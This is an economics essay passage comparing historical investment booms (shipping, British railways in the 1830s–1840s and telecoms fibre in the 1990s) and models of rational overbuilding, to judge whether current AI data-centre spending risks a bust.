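Suppose 20 owners have five ships each, and a surge in demand has raised yearly earnings from $4m to $12m a ship. Each ship added to the fleet lowers the earnings of every ship by $0.2m. If one owner orders two ships, earnings fall only to $11.6m a ship. If all 20 do, earnings fall back to $4m. An owner who expects rivals to order only half as many ships as they do will forecast $7.8m, and will pay too much for a ship. If all 20 owners order two ships and half of the extra demand fades before the ships arrive, earnings fall to zero.

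Doshchyn disputes this account. With data to 2020, high earnings, prices or investment predicted low returns in only three of nine tests, and the estimated effect of earnings was less than half the size Greenwood and Hanson had found. A stricter statistical test weakened the result. Correcting for changes in ship size reduced the estimated effect of earnings by about 40%, and adding ten years of data reduced it by about another 30%.

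The remaining relationship came from recessions. When ship prices fell by one standard deviation during a recession, returns were about 12 percentage points higher over the next year and 25 points higher over the next two. Outside recessions, Doshchyn found no reliable relationship, so good times did not predictably lead to bad returns. The proposed explanation is a shortage of cash. In a slump, indebted owners have to sell and the natural buyers are also short of money, so the few who can buy get ships for less than they are worth.

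This seriously challenges the idea that shipowners overreact in booms, but it gives little support to the payback argument. Doshchyn measured returns on ships bought at market prices. If buyers in a boom know that earnings will fall, they pay less, and their return can be normal even though earnings collapse. Moutzouris and Nomikos found that when ships earn a lot relative to their price, their earnings grow less afterwards. Earnings divided by price is the inverse of the payback period, so in shipping a short payback period has been a sign that earnings are about to weaken.

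### Two railway booms in Britain

The British railway boom of the 1830s is the best historical case for building more. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) describes how investors committed more than 8% of a year's national output to new lines and, after cost overruns, spent about twice that. The investment looked bad for years. By January 1840, investors had put £18.0m into a group of main lines that excluded the three most established, and the stock market valued their shares in those lines at £14.9m.

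Then the lines opened and became busy. Someone who bought one share in the London and South Western Railway and met every later call for money had paid in £95.50 by the end of 1843, nearly double the £50 they had expected. Their holding was worth £172, and by late 1844 it paid dividends of 9.7% a year on the money invested, compared with about 3% on government bonds. Across 52 established railways, dividends rose from 4.3% of invested capital in early 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847.

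Those returns encouraged investors to build much more. Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, although companies did not build all of it. Spending peaked in 1847 at about £44m, close to the national government's whole budget of about £50m, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Odlyzko estimates that the railway booms of the 1840s and the 1860s each absorbed 15–20% of a year's output.

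Before the crash, returns on new railway lines fell behind those on established ones. Across most of the industry, the return on shareholders' money rose from 4.4% in 1843 to 5.1% in 1844, then slipped to 4.7% in 1845 and kept falling as companies spent more on lines that earned little. Yet dividends on the established lines kept rising until mid-1847. An investor who judged the next railway by dividends on the established ones would have seen improving figures for two years after the industry's average return began to fall.

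Odlyzko argues that reliable figures available at the time showed traffic would be too low to produce the expected profits. Investors ignored these figures, partly because critics of the 1830s boom had been wrong. By the end of 1849, railway shares were at their lowest level of the decade. Construction still continued, because companies that had already spent most of the money preferred a small return from a finished line to nothing from an abandoned one.

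The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway. They originally cost £50, rose to £120, paid a 10% dividend for some years and had fallen to £20 by late 1849. Someone who bought at £120 lost £100 before dividends, but £70 of the purchase price was profit for earlier shareholders, and at most £50 had gone into the railway. The fall in share prices therefore greatly overstates how much investment was wasted.

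Passengers and businesses gained a national railway network and could use each line as soon as it opened. In 1855 The Economist praised the railways as engineering but judged that "commercially, they are great failures". The damage was also fairly limited. According to *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), the financial historian William Quinn takes comfort from the 1840s because a bust has limited effects when banks have stayed out of the boom.

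### Fibre without traffic

American telecoms companies in the late 1990s had much weaker evidence of profit than the railway investors did, and relied mainly on traffic. Executives at UUNET, the internet business of WorldCom, told audiences that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was roughly doubling every year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000 times at the claimed rate but only eight times at the actual one, so a network built for the claimed rate would have been almost empty.

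Odlyzko estimates that about $100bn was wasted on long-distance fibre networks in the United States as part of a wider investment boom. *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* (Li, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that American investment in equipment and intellectual property peaked at 11.5% of national output in 2000. In the first quarter of 2026 it was only slightly lower.

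Several companies had laid cables along the same routes, and better equipment let each fibre carry more signals, so capacity grew faster than cable mileage. The price of long-distance capacity collapsed. Much of the fibre stayed dark, meaning nobody had connected the equipment needed to use it. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002.

Internet companies, their customers, and buyers who acquired networks for less than they had cost to build all got cheap capacity. But at first the public gained less from each dollar than it had from the railways, because unlit cables carried no traffic.

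### How rational investors can build too much

A bust doesn't prove that investors were foolish. In Li's model, a new technology will multiply productivity by some number A, but only once the economy has installed enough new capital to use the technology fully. Investors know how likely each value of A is, but they can learn the true value only by building.

Let K₀ be the capital that existed before the technology arrived, K the capital now and α the exponent that governs how output rises with capital. Output is then:

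Y = K₀^(α−1) × K, until capital reaches the amount the technology can use

Y = A × K^α, after that

Before the limit, output rises in proportion to capital, so the last machine before the limit earns as much as the first. At the limit, the return on another machine drops to α times its previous level. If α is one-third, the return falls by two-thirds, to the interest rate. Further building pushes the return lower. High returns on recent investment show that investors haven't reached the limit yet, but not how far away it is.

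The right amount of capital is 2.8 times the original if productivity will double and 5.2 times if it will triple. Investors who build for a tripling but get a doubling have 84% too much capital, and their last machine earns a return of only two-thirds of the interest rate.

Whether investment speeds up as investors learn depends on what they believed at the start. Li gives a condition that is enough to make it accelerate:

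H(γA) / H(A) < 1/γ, for every A and every γ > 1

H is the hazard rate, which measures how likely the limit is to be just ahead, given that investors haven't reached it yet. The condition means that each time investors expand without hitting the limit, another expansion of the same percentage becomes less likely to hit it. Larger steps therefore become worth taking, until one overshoots the limit. Investors with such beliefs see a real chance of very large gains. Li's example is a truncated Cauchy distribution, which has a long tail of large gains, but by the formula it meets the condition only for productivity gains above about 2.5-fold.

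Suppose the next round of building costs $100bn and has an 80% chance of being worth $180bn and a 20% chance of being worth $20bn. Its average value is $148bn, so investors should build. If they face the same odds four times in a row, there is a 59% chance that at least one round will lose $80bn, even though every decision was sound.

In an earlier numerical example by Li, a large enough advance produces a nine-year boom before investors overshoot. The model treats the economy as one firm, but Li suggests a winner-takes-all race between many firms could produce the same boom, though nobody learns about the technology from money spent only to beat rivals.

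Li's model and Greenwood and Hanson's both predict a boom followed by a bust, so a single episode can't show which is right. Investors in Li's model are correct on average and sometimes stop too early, whereas shipowners in Greenwood and Hanson's make the same mistake every time. Doshchyn's challenge matters because distinguishing the models requires evidence from many booms in the same industry.

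### When prices fall but the capital remains

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy that can settle at either a low or a high level of capital, and that needs a period of excessive optimism to reach the better, higher level. AI equipment does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. As these owners get richer, they save more, which lowers the long-run interest rate, and a lower rate makes it worthwhile to keep more equipment.

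Investors who valued the equipment correctly would never get from the low level to the high one, because the interest rate falls only after they have built enough. Optimistic investors can, because they start by overestimating the return, which raises the value of equipment and speeds up building. They are still rational, because they revise their estimate correctly as evidence arrives.

The outcome depends on when investors lose their optimism. Suppose the high level can sustain itself once the economy has $5tn of AI equipment. If optimism fades at $6tn, equipment prices fall but the stock is still worth maintaining. If it fades at $4tn, investors let the stock shrink and the economy returns to where it started.

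In Caballero's model, workers gain if the transition succeeds, because their wages rise even though their share of total income falls. The capitalists, who cut their own consumption to fund the boom, are left with assets that have fallen in price. The model may be a reason for society to welcome the building, but it doesn't show that the company paying for the next cluster will profit.

The capital remains only if owners keep replacing worn-out machines. At a 25% yearly loss of value, replacement costs $250bn a year for every $1tn of AI equipment, compared with about $40bn for a $1tn fleet of ships that last 25 years. What remains after a boom therefore depends much more on investors' willingness to keep spending after the bust for chips than it does for ships.

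### How AI clusters differ

Because chips last years and fibre cables last decades, a glut of chips is shorter but more expensive for their owners. Suppose an industry has twice the capacity its customers need and demand grows by 20% a year. If the capacity is fibre, which barely wears out, demand catches up in 3.8 years. If it is chips, and owners retire 20% of them each year without replacing them, the surplus disappears in 1.7 years. However, the surplus lasts for about a third of a chip's five-year life, compared with only 15% of a cable's 25-year life.

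AI computing capacity is full, and AI companies already have more customers than they can serve. This is an important difference from the telecoms boom, when much of the fibre was never used, but not from the shipping and railway booms. Shipowners ordered more ships when their existing ones were full, and investors financed new railway lines that later disappointed them while the established railways were raising their dividends each year.

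Fast payback is a better reason to expect existing investors to fare differently. A railway paying 7% a year took about 14 years to return its cost, so the crash came long before most shareholders had recovered their money. The owner of a cluster that opened in 2025 and earned Huang's $40bn a year could have recovered the cost before any bust, but that doesn't protect someone whose cluster opens in 2028.

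The largest AI builders are profitable and can survive a loss that would bankrupt a telecoms company or a neocloud. That makes a chain of failures less likely, though growing debt weakens the comparison with the 1840s, when banks were less exposed. Being able to survive a loss doesn't raise the return on the next cluster. If Doshchyn is right about slumps, a company with plenty of cash may even do better by holding some back and buying from owners forced to sell.

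Competition in AI is also more concentrated than in shipping. The largest dry bulk owner has about 3% of the fleet, and nobody can easily track what all the others will order. A few hyperscalers account for much of the spending on AI and announce their plans to investors, so they should find it easier to allow for each other's building. But they may keep building anyway if each is trying to win the same market.

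### What a few cases can establish

The BIS warned in June 2026 that the AI boom resembles earlier booms in canals, railways and the internet. Those booms ended when investment fell, causing recessions, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning*. The resemblance is real, but people usually choose such examples because they ended badly. Odlyzko points out that Charles Kindleberger's standard history, *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, explicitly left out expansions that didn't lead to a financial crisis. Most of the literature omits or misdescribes the successful railway boom of the 1830s.

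Counting every case wouldn't establish the odds of success either. Odlyzko told Harford that of Britain's three great railway booms, only the one in the 1830s was a success for investors who persevered. If the three are treated as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of success runs from about 1% to 91%. But they weren't independent, because the first boom's success helped cause the second boom's failure. The shipping data are much better, but they cover 45 years, which is only 22 separate two-year periods, and many of the extremes come from one exceptional boom and bust from 2006 to 2009.

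A single case can still disprove a general rule. The 1840s show that high returns on existing assets don't guarantee a return on new ones, even when the technology works and people use it. Investors can also do well from a huge, speculative building boom, as they did in the 1830s. Whether a boom counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. In January 1840, most of the new railways were worth less than they had cost, so the boom of the 1830s would have counted as a failure.
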